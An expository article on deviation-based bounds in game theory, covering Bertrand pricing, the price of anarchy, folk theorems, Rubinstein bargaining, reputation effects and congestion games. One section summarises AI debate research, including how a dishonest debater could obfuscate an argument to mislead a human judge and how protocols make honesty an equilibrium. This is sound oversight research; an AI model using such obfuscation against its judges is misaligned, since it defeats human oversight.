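# Deviation-based arguments in game theory: bounding equilibrium outcomes with hypothetical unilateral deviations

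## Equilibrium as a set of inequalities

In game theory, what each participant gets depends on the others' choices as well as her own. The main notion of a stable outcome is the equilibrium, in which no participant can gain by changing only her own behaviour. So in any equilibrium, even one that nobody has computed, each participant earns at least what she would have earned by acting differently while the others kept their choices. In a deviation-based argument, one chooses a specific alternative action and calculates what it would have earned her, or a lower bound on that amount. The result is a lower bound on what she earns in equilibrium. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand argued roughly this way about prices in 1883. Since the late 1990s, computer scientists have used the same step to bound network delays and the value that auctions waste.

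### Players, strategies and deviations

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, set out the form that most later work follows: a finite set of players, a set of strategies for each of them, and for each a payoff function that assigns her a number for every combination of strategies. Write s for such a combination, or outcome, uᵢ(s) for player i's payoff there, and s₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except i. A unilateral deviation is a change of strategy by one player while all the others keep theirs. If i moves from sᵢ to s′ᵢ, the outcome becomes (s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ). The outcome s is a Nash equilibrium if no unilateral deviation pays:

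uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative s′ᵢ.

Each pair of a player i and an alternative strategy s′ᵢ gives one equilibrium inequality. For costs, such as travel times, the inequality reverses to Cᵢ(s) ≤ Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

In a pure Nash equilibrium, every player chooses a single strategy with certainty. For example, two drivers choosing between two identical roads take one each, and neither would gain by joining the other. Rock-paper-scissors has no pure equilibrium, because at least one player always gains by switching. Its only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that players randomize. Each plays the three moves with probability one third, and every deviation then earns zero on average. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize. Randomizing does not add to the inequalities that must be checked. The payoff of a mixture is a weighted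 average of the payoffs of its pure strategies, so if no pure strategy beats the equilibrium, no mixture does. A game with two players and three strategies each therefore requires checking only six inequalities.

Players also often know things that their rivals do not. A player's private information is called her type, which in an auction is usually her value for the item. Her strategy is a rule that specifies an action for each type she might have. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each player knows her own type and only the distribution of the others' types, and no player of any type can raise her expected payoff by deviating. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) gives a standard example, a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. Two bidders have values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and in equilibrium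 each bids half her value. If one bidder follows this rule, her bid is uniform between 0 and ½, so a rival with value v who bids b in that range wins with probability 2b and has an expected payoff of 2b(v − b). The rival's best bid is v/2, with an expected payoff of v²/2.

At the equilibrium everyone does what the equilibrium prescribes, and the deviation is only considered in the analysis, which is why Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, speaks of a "hypothetical deviation". The inequality holds for every alternative, so the analyst may choose whichever is most useful. It need not be the player's best alternative, or even one that would occur to her. A poor choice gives a weaker bound, but still a valid one. In the auction just described, the deviation "bid zero" proves only that a bidder earns at least nothing. The deviation "bid a quarter of your value"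 wins with probability v/2 and proves that she earns at least 3v²/8, which is three quarters of her equilibrium payoff.

That calculation was easy because the rival's rule was known. In a typical application, the payoff from deviating depends on s₋ᵢ, which is unknown because it is part of the equilibrium that nobody has solved for. So the analyst looks for a deviation whose payoff she can bound without knowing much about the other players' strategies.

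### Two sellers and a price cut

Two sellers offer the same good to 100 buyers, and each unit costs the seller 2. Each buyer wants one unit, will pay up to 10 for it, and goes to the cheaper seller. If the prices match, the buyers split evenly.

Suppose both sellers charge 6. Each sells 50 units at a margin of 4 and earns 200. If one of them cut her price to 5.99 while the other stayed at 6, she would sell 100 units at a margin of 3.99 and earn 399, so a shared price of 6 is not an equilibrium. The same argument rules out any shared price p above 2 and up to 10. Either seller could get the whole market at almost the same margin by cutting her price slightly, so in equilibrium each must already earn nearly 100(p − 2). But the two of them together earn only 100(p − 2), so they cannot both earn that much.

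The example contains three different uses of a deviation, and it helps to keep them apart.

To rule out an outcome, it is enough to find one player with a profitable deviation. Comparing 399 with 200 rules out the price of 6 without considering the other seller's incentives. Nash described a longer version of this argument, which he called "contradiction-type analysis". It assumes that an equilibrium has strategies within a certain region, then derives further conditions until two of them contradict each other. He applied it to a simplified three-player poker game. Together with dominance, which discards any strategy that some other strategy beats whatever the rivals do, it reduced the unknown probabilities to four, which a system of equations then determined.

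A bound on one player's payoff does not rule out any outcomes by itself. In any pure equilibrium where the rival charges a price q between 2 and 10, a seller could earn nearly 100(q − 2) by pricing just under q. Her equilibrium payoff is therefore at least 100(q − 2), whatever price she charges.

Bounding a total means writing one inequality per player and adding them. At a shared price p, the floors on the two sellers' profits add up to 200(p − 2), but their actual profits total only 100(p − 2). The sum rules out every shared price above 2 however the tied buyers divide, whether 70 go to one seller and 30 to the other or all 100 go to one. The analyst therefore does not have to work out which seller has a motive to cut its price.

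The word "nearly" depends on which deviations are available. If prices come in whole cents, the smallest possible cut is 0.01, so each seller must earn at least 100(p − 2.01). Adding the two inequalities gives 200(p − 2.01) ≤ 100(p − 2), or p ≤ 2.02. This bound is exact when the sellers split sales evenly. At a shared price of 2.02 each seller earns 1.00, and she would also earn 1.00 by cutting to 2.01, so she has no reason to deviate. Restricting prices to whole cents removes some deviations and their inequalities, which allows more equilibria.

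Ruling out every shared price above 2 also does not prove that an equilibrium exists. Both sellers charging 2 is an equilibrium with zero profit for each, because a seller who raised her price would sell nothing and one who lowered it would lose money. Unequal prices are never an equilibrium. If the lower price is between 2 and 10, the higher-priced seller would gain by undercutting it. If it is 2, the lower-priced seller would gain by raising hers slightly. If it is below 2, the lower-priced seller is selling at a loss.

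Bertrand himself did not complete the argument. In his 1883 review of a book by the economist Augustin Cournot, he considered two owners of identical springs and observed that, from any common price, an owner who alone cut his price would "double his revenue if his rival lets him do so". The last clause makes the deviation unilateral. Bertrand concluded that the price would fall without limit and that the problem had no solution. Magnan de Bornier (1992), in *Cournot-Bertrand Debate*, prints the review in English and argues that Bertrand misread Cournot, and that later economists overrated Bertrand's part in the price-setting model now named after him.

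*Correlated equilibria in homogenous good Bertrand competition* (Jann and Schottmüller, 2014) shows that price equal to cost remains the only equilibrium even if the sellers randomize and some device sends each of them a private recommendation on what to charge. The proof sets costs at zero and proceeds by contradiction. Let p̄ be the top of the range of prices at which buyers actually buy, and suppose p̄ is positive. A seller can then deviate by charging ¾p̄ whenever she would have charged between ¾p̄ and p̄. On sales she would have made anyway, she gives up at most a third of the new price per unit. But the two sellers are in symmetric positions, so within that band she is just as likely to have been the more expensive one, and in those cases she now takes a market she would have lost. The gain outweighs the loss, so p̄ cannot be positive. The proof needs p̄ to be finite, which the paper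 ensures by assuming that a monopolist's profit is bounded (it is 800 in the example above). Without that assumption, earlier work cited in the paper found randomized equilibria with positive profits.

### Welfare and the price of anarchy

The usual measure of an equilibrium's overall quality is welfare, the sum of all payoffs. In an auction, this sum includes the seller's revenue, so the winner's payment cancels out, and the welfare from selling a single item is the winner's value for it.

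Whether an equilibrium is efficient can depend entirely on whose payoffs the welfare sum includes. If the sum includes the buyers, welfare in the two-seller market is 800 at every shared price from 2 to 10, because the price only moves money between buyers and sellers, so the equilibrium is efficient. Counting only the sellers, the best outcome is a total of 800 at a shared price of 10, and the equilibrium total is 0.

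The price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the optimum. For costs, it is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost, so it is at least 1. For welfare, it is the welfare of the worst equilibrium divided by the highest possible welfare, so it is at most 1. A cost ratio of 3/2 means that selfish play can cost 50% more than the optimum, and a welfare ratio of 1/2 means that it can lose half of the optimal welfare. Some papers use the reciprocal for welfare, so a guarantee of one half appears as 2. Researchers usually state the price of anarchy for a whole class of games, meaning the worst ratio for any game in the class.

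Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the measure in *Worst-case equilibria* (1999), originally calling it the "coordination ratio". Earlier work had mostly compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, which measures what players might achieve by implicit coordination. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou wanted to know how much a lack of coordination could worsen the outcome.

Their model is a set of m identical parallel links. Each agent sends some traffic over one link and suffers a delay equal to all the traffic on it, and the cost to the system is the expected load of the busiest link. If two agents with one unit of traffic each choose between two links by tossing a coin, they are in equilibrium, since either link gives an agent an expected delay of 1.5. The busiest link carries 2 units half the time and 1 unit otherwise, so the cost is 1.5, compared with 1 if each agent took a different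 link. In the journal version, *Worst-case Equilibria* (2009), Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou prove that the cost of an equilibrium on two identical links is never more than 3/2 times the lowest possible cost, however many agents there are.

One step of their analysis is a simple deviation argument. If an agent with traffic w, in a system with total traffic W, moved entirely to some link, her expected delay would be w plus the average traffic the others put there. In equilibrium her expected delay is no higher than it would be on any link, so it is at most the average over all m links, which is w + (W − w)/m. Because of the averaging, this bound does not depend on how the others divide their traffic among the links. The optimum is at least W/m, because some link must carry at least the average load, and at least w, because the agent's traffic must go somewhere. Her expected delay is therefore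 at most 2 − 1/m times the optimum.

The equilibrium inequalities bound each agent's expected delay but not the expected load of the busiest link. If m agents with one unit of load each choose among m links at random, each expects a delay below 2, yet the expected load of the busiest link grows roughly as log m / log log m. An objective that is the sum of the players' costs or payoffs is easier to handle, because adding up the equilibrium inequalities bounds it directly. In Roughgarden's smooth games, the sum of the players' costs or payoffs after their unilateral deviations satisfies a suitable bound at every outcome, not only at equilibria.

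### Why bound an equilibrium instead of finding it

One reason to bound equilibrium outcomes is that a game may have too many equilibria. Nash's paper includes a game in which two players each pick one of two options and get 1 apiece if they match and −10 apiece if they do not. Matching on either option is an equilibrium, with a payoff of 1 each. It is also an equilibrium for both players to choose by tossing a fair coin, with an expected payoff of −4.5 each. The inequalities do not determine which of the three will occur. In the network model, the number of equilibria is in general exponential in the number of agents and links, as Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou note. A bound on the worst equilibrium applies to all of them, so there is no need to predict which will occur.

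The other reason is that even one equilibrium may be too hard to find. If one of the two bidders in the auction above has a value between 0 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, the equilibrium changes from "bid half" to a pair of formulas with square roots. For most pairs of value distributions, according to Roughgarden and colleagues, no closed formula exists.

Finding an equilibrium is hard in general, even with a computer. Nash's existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem and gives no efficient method for finding the equilibrium. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005) showed that with four or more players the task is complete for a class called PPAD. This makes it one of the hardest in a family of search problems that always have solutions but have no known fast algorithm. Later work extended the hardness result to two players and to close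 approximations.

Even a rough approximation to an equilibrium may be hard to compute. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance from equilibrium by the most that any player could gain through a unilateral deviation. With payoffs between 0 and 1, this gain is never more than 1. For two players, fast algorithms can find outcomes where it is at most about 0.31. But for any fixed tolerance below 1, even 0.99, there is some constant number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an outcome within that tolerance, provided that a standard problem in PPAD takes nearly exponential time.

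Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2025) prove in *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* that when bidders' values may be correlated, and values and bids are discrete, it is NP-hard even to decide whether a first-price auction has a pure Bayes-Nash equilibrium. However, *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2026) cites an earlier efficient approximation scheme for independent values, provided that the bidders agree on the distributions and the auctioneer breaks ties evenly.

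An equilibrium inequality holds whether or not anyone can find the equilibrium, which makes the method attractive when equilibria are hard to compute. But if no computer can find the equilibrium, it is not obvious why the players would, and Roughgarden points out that a bound on equilibria means little if play never reaches one. Part of the answer is that some deviation arguments use very little of the equilibrium assumption, so they also apply to players who have learned from repeated play to keep their regret low. A player's regret is how much more she would have earned over past rounds by playing her best fixed strategy throughout.

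## Deviations that guarantee one player a payoff

The crudest lower bound on the payoff from a player's best deviation comes from assuming that her rivals do their worst. Her minmax payoff is the minimum, over the others' strategies, of the maximum she can get against them. She earns it when the others choose the strategies that hurt her most and she then gives her best reply. In a Nash equilibrium she already gives a best reply to the others' strategies, which cannot be worse for her than the worst they could choose, so she earns at least her minmax payoff.

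In rock-paper-scissors this floor is 0, because every reply has an expected payoff of 0 against a rival who randomizes evenly. It is also 0 for a seller in the two-seller market, because she cannot make a profit when her rival charges 2. In both games each player's equilibrium payoff equals the floor. In Nash's matching game the floor is −4.5, which is the payoff in the coin-tossing equilibrium, and the other two equilibria give higher payoffs.

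### Repetition and the folk theorems

Now suppose the two sellers meet every day, and each values a profit tomorrow at a fraction δ, called the discount factor, of the same profit today. A patient player has a δ close to 1. Both sellers plan to charge 10 until someone charges a different price, and to charge 2 forever after that. If both follow the plan, each earns 400 a day. A seller who cuts her price to 9.99 earns 799 that day and nothing afterwards, so the cut lowers her total discounted profit if δ is at least one half.

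The rival's strategy stays fixed, as the definition of a unilateral deviation requires, but it is now a plan that includes a reaction to price cuts. The undercutting argument that ruled out every shared price above 2 therefore no longer works. The minmax floor still holds in the repeated game. On each day, whatever has happened before, a player can give her best reply to what the others' plans prescribe for that day, which earns her at least her minmax payoff. The others cannot push her below it by threatening to punish her later, because she can give her best reply on those days too.

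Often, the minmax payoff is the best lower bound on what a player gets in equilibrium. According to folk theorems, if the players are patient enough, roughly every combination of payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than her minmax payoff is an equilibrium outcome.

*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) illustrates this with a firm that sells to a new customer in every period. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer buys a customized or a standard product without seeing the effort in advance. The first number in each cell is the firm's payoff.

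| | Customized | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort earns the firm at least 1 whatever the customer buys, so no equilibrium gives the firm less than 1. The firm can't guarantee itself more, because it earns at most 1 when the customer buys the standard product. Low effort and the standard product in every period is an equilibrium that gives the firm exactly 1. If the firm is patient, another equilibrium gives it 2. In that equilibrium, the firm always exerts high effort and customers buy the customized product until they see low effort once.

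The firm cannot average more than 2 in equilibrium. A customer buys the customized product only if she expects high effort with probability at least one half, so whenever she might buy it, the firm's strategy gives high effort positive probability, and high effort never gives the firm more than 2. When she is sure to buy the standard product, the firm gets at most 1. A firm that exerted high effort whenever its equilibrium strategy gave it positive probability would therefore average at most 2. This deviation yields the same payoff as the equilibrium strategy, because a player who randomizes must be indifferent between the options she might choose. Every payoff from 1 to 2 is possible in equilibrium if the firm is patient enough. *Reputation* (Manea 2016) attributes the general result for one long-lived player and a series of short-lived ones to Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin.

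To prove that a player is guaranteed a higher payoff, the analyst has to know something about how the other players would respond to the deviation. In bargaining, it is enough to require that players respond sensibly to unexpected offers.

### Alternating offers

In a bargaining game that Ariel Rubinstein solved in 1982, two players divide a cake of size 1. One proposes a split, and the game ends if the other accepts. If she rejects it, they swap roles and try again one period later. Each period of delay multiplies a player's payoff by δ.

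The minmax payoff is 0 for both players, because either can hold the other to 0 by refusing every offer and demanding the whole cake. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray 2006) shows that any split is therefore a Nash equilibrium outcome. Both players always propose that split and refuse anything less than their part of it. These refusals are not credible. With δ = 0.9, a player who expects half the cake tomorrow values it at 0.45 today, yet under her strategy she would refuse 0.49. Nash equilibrium permits this because nobody ever offers 0.49. Subgame perfect equilibrium is stricter, because the strategies must form a Nash equilibrium from every point of the game onwards, including points reached only if someone deviates.

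This requirement leaves a single division. Rasmusen (2001) calls Rubinstein's own proof difficult and tentatively traces an easier one to Shaked and Sutton's (1984) *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, which models a firm that can switch, with some friction, between rival workers. The easier proof defines M and m as the highest and lowest shares that a proposer gets in any subgame perfect equilibrium. It uses one deviation to bound each, without solving for the equilibrium. The game after a rejection is the original game with the roles swapped, so M and m also bound the next proposer's share.

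Take the proposer first. If the responder rejects, she becomes the proposer and gets at most M one period later, which is worth at most δM now. She therefore accepts any offer above δM. By offering a hair more than that, the proposer can always secure almost 1 − δM, so

m ≥ 1 − δM.

The other inequality comes from the responder's option to reject. As the next proposer she is sure of at least m, worth δm now, so she refuses anything below δm. If the two agree today, the proposer therefore keeps at most 1 − δm. She might instead make an offer that she knows the other will refuse. Then the other player takes at least m next period, leaving her at most 1 − m, worth δ − δm today, which is less than 1 − δm. Either way,

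M ≤ 1 − δm.

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives m ≥ 1 − δ(1 − δm), and hence m ≥ 1/(1 + δ). Substituting the first into the second gives M ≤ 1/(1 + δ). Since m cannot exceed M, both equal 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9 the proposer gets 0.526 and the responder 0.474.

Applying the two bounds alternately tightens them. M is at most 1, so with δ = 0.9 the proposer is sure of at least 0.1, and therefore no proposer can get more than 0.91. A second round raises the lower bound to 0.181 and reduces the upper bound to about 0.837. Each round multiplies the gap between them by 0.81, so the gap converges to zero.

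The inequalities rule out every other equilibrium share, but they do not show that an equilibrium exists. In one equilibrium, each proposer asks for 1/(1 + δ), and each responder accepts δ/(1 + δ) or more. A responder who rejects δ/(1 + δ) gets 1/(1 + δ) one period later, which is worth the same to her. If the two players have different discount factors, the same steps give the first proposer (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). For example, a first proposer with δ₁ = 0.9 who faces a responder with δ₂ = 0.8 gets 0.714. If their discount factors are exchanged, she gets 0.357.

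With three players, the argument can fail. Suppose that whoever first rejects a proposal makes the next one. A proposer now has to satisfy two responders, each of whom might expect as much as δM from rejecting, so she is guaranteed only 1 − 2δM. If M is 1, this guarantee is negative, and therefore useless, when δ exceeds one half. M can be 1 for such δ, since Ray describes a construction by Herrero and Shaked in which one player takes the whole cake. If the proposer asks for a different division, some responder rejects it and is rewarded with the whole cake in the next round. The same threats support many other divisions, including inefficient ones. When δ is below one half, the two inequalities still determine the proposer's payoff, with 2δ in place of δ, and it is 1/(1 + 2δ).

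### Posing as a committed type

The firm with the stream of customers can also do better than its minmax payoff if customers are slightly unsure what type of firm it is. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance that it is a type that always exerts high effort, and a 99% chance that it is the ordinary firm whose payoffs the table shows. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved that this is enough to guarantee a patient ordinary firm nearly 2 in every Nash equilibrium.

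The deviation is to copy the committed type by exerting high effort in every period. The analyst then has to bound how long the customers could keep buying the standard product.

The customer might buy the standard product only in a bad period, meaning one in which she expects high effort with probability one half or less. Each customer sees what the firm did in earlier periods. If a customer expected high effort with probability p and the firm then delivers it, Bayes' rule divides the probability of the committed type by p. So this probability never falls while the firm keeps up high effort, and it at least doubles in each bad period. It starts at 0.01, so after six bad periods it is at least 0.64. Every later customer then expects high effort with probability at least 0.64, because the committed type is that likely, and buys the customized product, so there can be at most six bad periods.

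The firm loses most if the six bad periods come first, because it gives early periods the most weight. It then gets at least 0 in each of those periods and 2 in every later one. With δ = 0.99, its discounted average payoff per period is at least 2 × 0.99⁶, or about 1.88. The firm could have earned this by deviating, so its equilibrium payoff must be at least as high. Without the committed type, the lowest equilibrium payoff was 1.

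The floor depends much less on the prior than on the firm's patience, δ. Lowering the prior from 0.01 to 0.0001 allows up to thirteen bad periods, but at δ = 0.99 the floor falls only to about 1.76. If the prior stays at 0.01 and δ drops to 0.9, the floor falls to 1.06, barely above what the firm can get by shirking forever. At δ = 0.5 it is 0.03, so the minmax floor of 1 is the better bound.

This argument covers all Nash equilibria, while the bargaining proof needed subgame perfection. In bargaining, the deviation was an offer that no one makes in equilibrium, so Nash equilibrium did not restrict the response to it. Here the committed type would also produce a long run of high effort, so customers who see one cannot be sure it is a deviation. That history has positive probability in equilibrium, so customers must respond to it optimally.

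Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, notes that the proof requires little else. The prior may include any number of other unusual types. The customers only need to become convinced that the firm will exert high effort next time, not that it is committed. The ordinary firm need not behave like the committed type in equilibrium, and it may do even better by shirking occasionally.

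Counting bad periods works if customers see the firm's effort perfectly afterwards. When they do not, Fudenberg and Levine's 1992 sequel, *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, bounds the firm's payoff from below and above. If the outcomes that customers see are enough to identify the firm's strategy statistically, both bounds generally converge, as δ approaches 1, to the most the firm could get by publicly committing to a strategy. The original proof uses fairly advanced probability theory. Gossner's *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation* (2011) gives a short argument based on relative entropy, which measures how badly a forecast fits the truth. Relative entropy is the average, under the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the forecast probability.

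If the firm exerts high effort throughout, the sum of the customers' expected forecast errors over all periods, measured in this way, is at most log(1/μ), where μ is the prior probability of the committed type. For a prior of 0.01, this bound is 4.6. With perfect observation, each bad period adds at least log 2, or 0.69, to the sum, so there can again be at most six bad periods.

Suppose that customers see only a good or a bad review, and that a good one comes with probability 2/3 after high effort and 1/3 after low effort. A customer who thinks the two efforts equally likely expects a good review with probability 1/2 instead of the true 2/3. That error uses up only 0.057, so the expected number of bad periods may be as high as 81.

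In this game, Gossner's lower bound on the firm's payoff falls linearly from 2 to 0 as (1 − δ) log(1/μ) rises from 0 to the amount of log(1/μ) that one bad period uses up. With perfect observation and δ = 0.99, the bound is 1.87, slightly below the 1.88 from direct counting. With reviews, it is 0.37 at δ = 0.99, which is too low to be useful, but 1.84 at δ = 0.999. Mailath and Samuelson point out that, with these review probabilities and no committed type, the firm shirks forever in the only equilibrium and earns 1. So the 1% chance that the firm is the committed type helps the firm more when customers see less, provided that the firm is very patient.

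A committed type that randomizes can give an even higher floor. If the type exerts high effort two thirds of the time, customers who expect this still buy the customized product, and a firm that copies the type averages 2⅓. With perfect observation, a 1% prior on this type and δ = 0.999, the floor is 2.17, which is more than the firm gets in any equilibrium without uncertainty about its type.

The bound fails when other players cannot observe the deviation. Suppose a customer first decides whether to buy, and the firm chooses its effort only if she does. Not buying gives both sides 0. If she buys, high effort gives each of them 1, and low effort gives the firm 2 and the customer −1. There is an equilibrium in which no one buys and the firm earns 0, even though customers put positive probability on the committed type. The firm would like to demonstrate high effort, but it cannot do so unless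 someone buys.

The argument can also fail when the other player is long-lived. A customer who buys once needs to forecast only the firm's next action, while a long-lived opponent also cares about how the firm will react to his response. He may suspect that the firm will exert high effort only until he responds well to it, and then punish him. As long as he does not respond well, he never sees evidence against this suspicion.

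Wolitzky describes a result of Cripps and Thomas for a game in which two equally patient players each get 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. Even when each player has a small probability of being committed to B, there are equilibria in which both earn almost nothing. The bound does hold for a player who is much more patient than her opponent if the action she commits to already keeps him at his minmax payoff, since responding to it then can't leave him worse off.

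The floor also applies to the firm's payoff counted from the first period, and does not imply that its reputation lasts. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved that customers eventually learn they are dealing with the ordinary firm when observation is noisy and the committed action is not an equilibrium of the one-period game.

### Prover and estimator

The bargaining proof combined a lower bound on a player's payoff with an upper bound, and a recent proposal for training AI systems, called AI debate, does the same. Two systems argue about an answer that is too complicated for a person to check, and the person judges only the small point on which the argument ends. The game is zero-sum, and its designers want the answers given in equilibrium to be true.

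Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a protocol in which the honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument. Splitting a claim into parts and pursuing only one of them takes less work, but a dishonest debater can exploit this. For example, they can claim that a huge number is prime by claiming, for each of many ranges, that the range contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so some range does contain a factor, but neither debater can find out which.

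*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which the second debater doesn't have to search for a flawed subclaim. A prover answers a yes-or-no question and splits its claim into subclaims. An estimator only assigns them probabilities, and it may spread its doubt evenly across them. The prover picks one subclaim to split further and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The estimator's probabilities in the next round settle the bet, and a human judgment settles the last one. There are d levels of splitting, and the stakes rise by a factor ρ at each. Before the betting starts, the prover gets 1/ρ^(d+1) if a random draw from the estimator's first probability agrees with the prover's answer.

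On all but a small fraction of questions, an honest prover is guaranteed at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator. If the estimator is honest too, the prover gets exactly that amount. If the estimator misstates its first probability by some amount, it immediately gains that amount times 1/ρ^(d+1), but stands to lose ρ times as much on the first bet. It can delay the loss only by also misstating the probabilities of the subclaims, and then it faces the same loss one round later.

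This step assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that its way of splitting claims is ρ-stable, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most x, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρx. For example, the claim might be that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds do, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to reverse the verdict, and ρ is 4. If 50 out of 99 do, one flawed favourable study reverses it, and ρ is 50.

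The upper bound on the prover's payoff holds for every prover, honest or not, and does not require stability. For any prover, there is an estimator with somewhat more computing power whose probabilities the prover cannot distinguish from the true ones. Against this estimator, the prover gains almost nothing from its bets and is left with the opening reward, so its average payoff is at most its accuracy times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error.

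Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two in a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then gives its best response. If the prover deviated to honesty, the estimator would respond anew, but the argument still holds because the floor applies against every estimator. With payoffs measured in units of 1/ρ^(d+1) and ε = 0.01, honesty guarantees the prover at least 0.98, after an allowance for the exceptional questions. In an approximate equilibrium neither side could gain more than 0.01 by changing strategy, so the prover earns at least 0.97. It also earns at most its accuracy plus 0.02, so its accuracy is above 0.95, and in general above 1 − 5ε.

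Because the unit is small, the approximation has to be very close. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the unit is 1/256, and training would have to bring both systems to within 0.00004 of their best possible payoffs, in a game where the last bet alone can change the score by up to 1. The size of the estimator in the proof also grows with the inverse square of that tolerance.

The first version of this work, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using the conditional probabilities of subclaims, and the argument failed. The July 2026 version instead uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Three people who found and fixed the error are now coauthors.

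The same three and Brown-Cohen have since published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The prover also commits to an answer for each subclaim, and its opponent checks whether the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers. If it is, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated to give at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. After d rounds, a prover whose answer was wrong loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, while an honest prover with a stable argument always wins. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a prover with a wrong answer loses a single debate with probability at least 1/64, and has less than a 1% chance of winning 300 debates in a row.

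Honesty is now a dominant strategy for both sides, so neither has to predict the other and the order in which they commit no longer matters. The guarantee also holds for each question instead of on average. The drawback is the number of repetitions. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that can only put questions to the human judge, without knowing how the judge arrives at the answers, needs on the order of ρ^d repetitions.

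## Adding up deviations towards the optimum

A guarantee for one player does not bound how well the players do together. Bounding a total requires one deviation for each player, usually taken from the outcome being compared with the equilibrium. If s\* is an optimal outcome, meaning one with the lowest possible total cost, then player i's hypothetical deviation is to play s\*ᵢ, her part of that outcome.

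Roughgarden illustrated this with a small road network in a 2016 lecture. Two drivers have the same start and destination. The upper route begins with a road that takes 2x minutes when x drivers use it and ends with one that always takes 12. The lower route begins with a road that always takes 5 minutes and ends with one that takes 5x. A link that takes no time leads from the middle of the upper route to the middle of the lower one. The lowest possible total is 24 minutes, with one driver taking the upper route in 14 and the other taking the lower route in 10. In equilibrium, both take the 2x road, the link and the 5x road, so each needs 4 + 10 = 14 minutes, for a total of 28.

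Suppose each driver considers switching alone to her route in the optimum. The driver who switches to the upper route would share its first road and need 4 + 12 = 16 minutes. The driver who switches to the lower route would share its last road and need 5 + 10 = 15 minutes. Neither gains by switching, and adding the two equilibrium inequalities gives 28 ≤ 31.

In each of the two terms that add up to 31, one driver follows the optimum and the other follows the equilibrium, so 31 is not the total cost of any outcome. To bound the price of anarchy, the analyst still has to compare these mixed terms with the optimal and equilibrium totals.

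### Smooth games

Roughgarden gave this comparison a general form. Write C(s) for the sum of all players' costs in the outcome s. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two outcomes s and s\*,

Σᵢ Cᵢ(s\*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · C(s\*) + μ · C(s).

If μ is below 1, a bound on every pure Nash equilibrium s follows in three lines:

C(s) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(s)
 ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(s\*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)
 ≤ λ · C(s\*) + μ · C(s).

The first line is the definition of total cost, the second adds one equilibrium inequality per player, and the third is smoothness. Moving μ · C(s) to the left and dividing by 1 − μ gives

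C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s\*).

μ measures how much of the existing congestion the deviating players encounter. If μ reaches 1, the right-hand side contains the whole equilibrium cost, and the inequality no longer bounds that cost.

The proof uses the equilibrium assumption only in the second line, and only for the deviations to s\*. Smoothness has to hold at every outcome, which is more than the proof for pure equilibria needs, and this stronger requirement may give a worse bound. In congestion games it does not, at least in the worst case.

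### Drivers who share roads

In a congestion game, each player chooses one of several permitted combinations of resources, such as roads. The cost of a resource to each of its users depends only on how many players use it. Costs are affine if a resource with x users costs each of them ax + b, where a and b are not negative. Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein (2005), in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, and Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*, independently proved that the price of anarchy of pure equilibria in congestion games with affine costs is exactly 5/2.

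For the upper bound, look at a single resource that z players use in the equilibrium and y players use in the optimum. A player who switches to her optimal strategy finds at most z + 1 users there, including herself. Exactly y players have this resource in their optimal strategies, so it adds at most y(a(z + 1) + b) to the summed costs of deviating. It adds y(ay + b) to the optimal cost and z(az + b) to the equilibrium cost. The comparison rests on an inequality for nonnegative whole numbers:

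y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

To check it, multiply by 3 and move everything to one side, which leaves z² − 3yz + 5y² − 3y ≥ 0. For y = 0 the left side is z². For y = 1 it is (z − 1)(z − 2), which is negative between 1 and 2 but never at a whole number. For y of 2 or more, its smallest value over all z is y(11y − 12)/4, which is positive. (Christodoulou and Koutsoupias print the inequality with the two coefficients swapped, a version that fails at y = 1 and z = 0, but they apply it correctly.)

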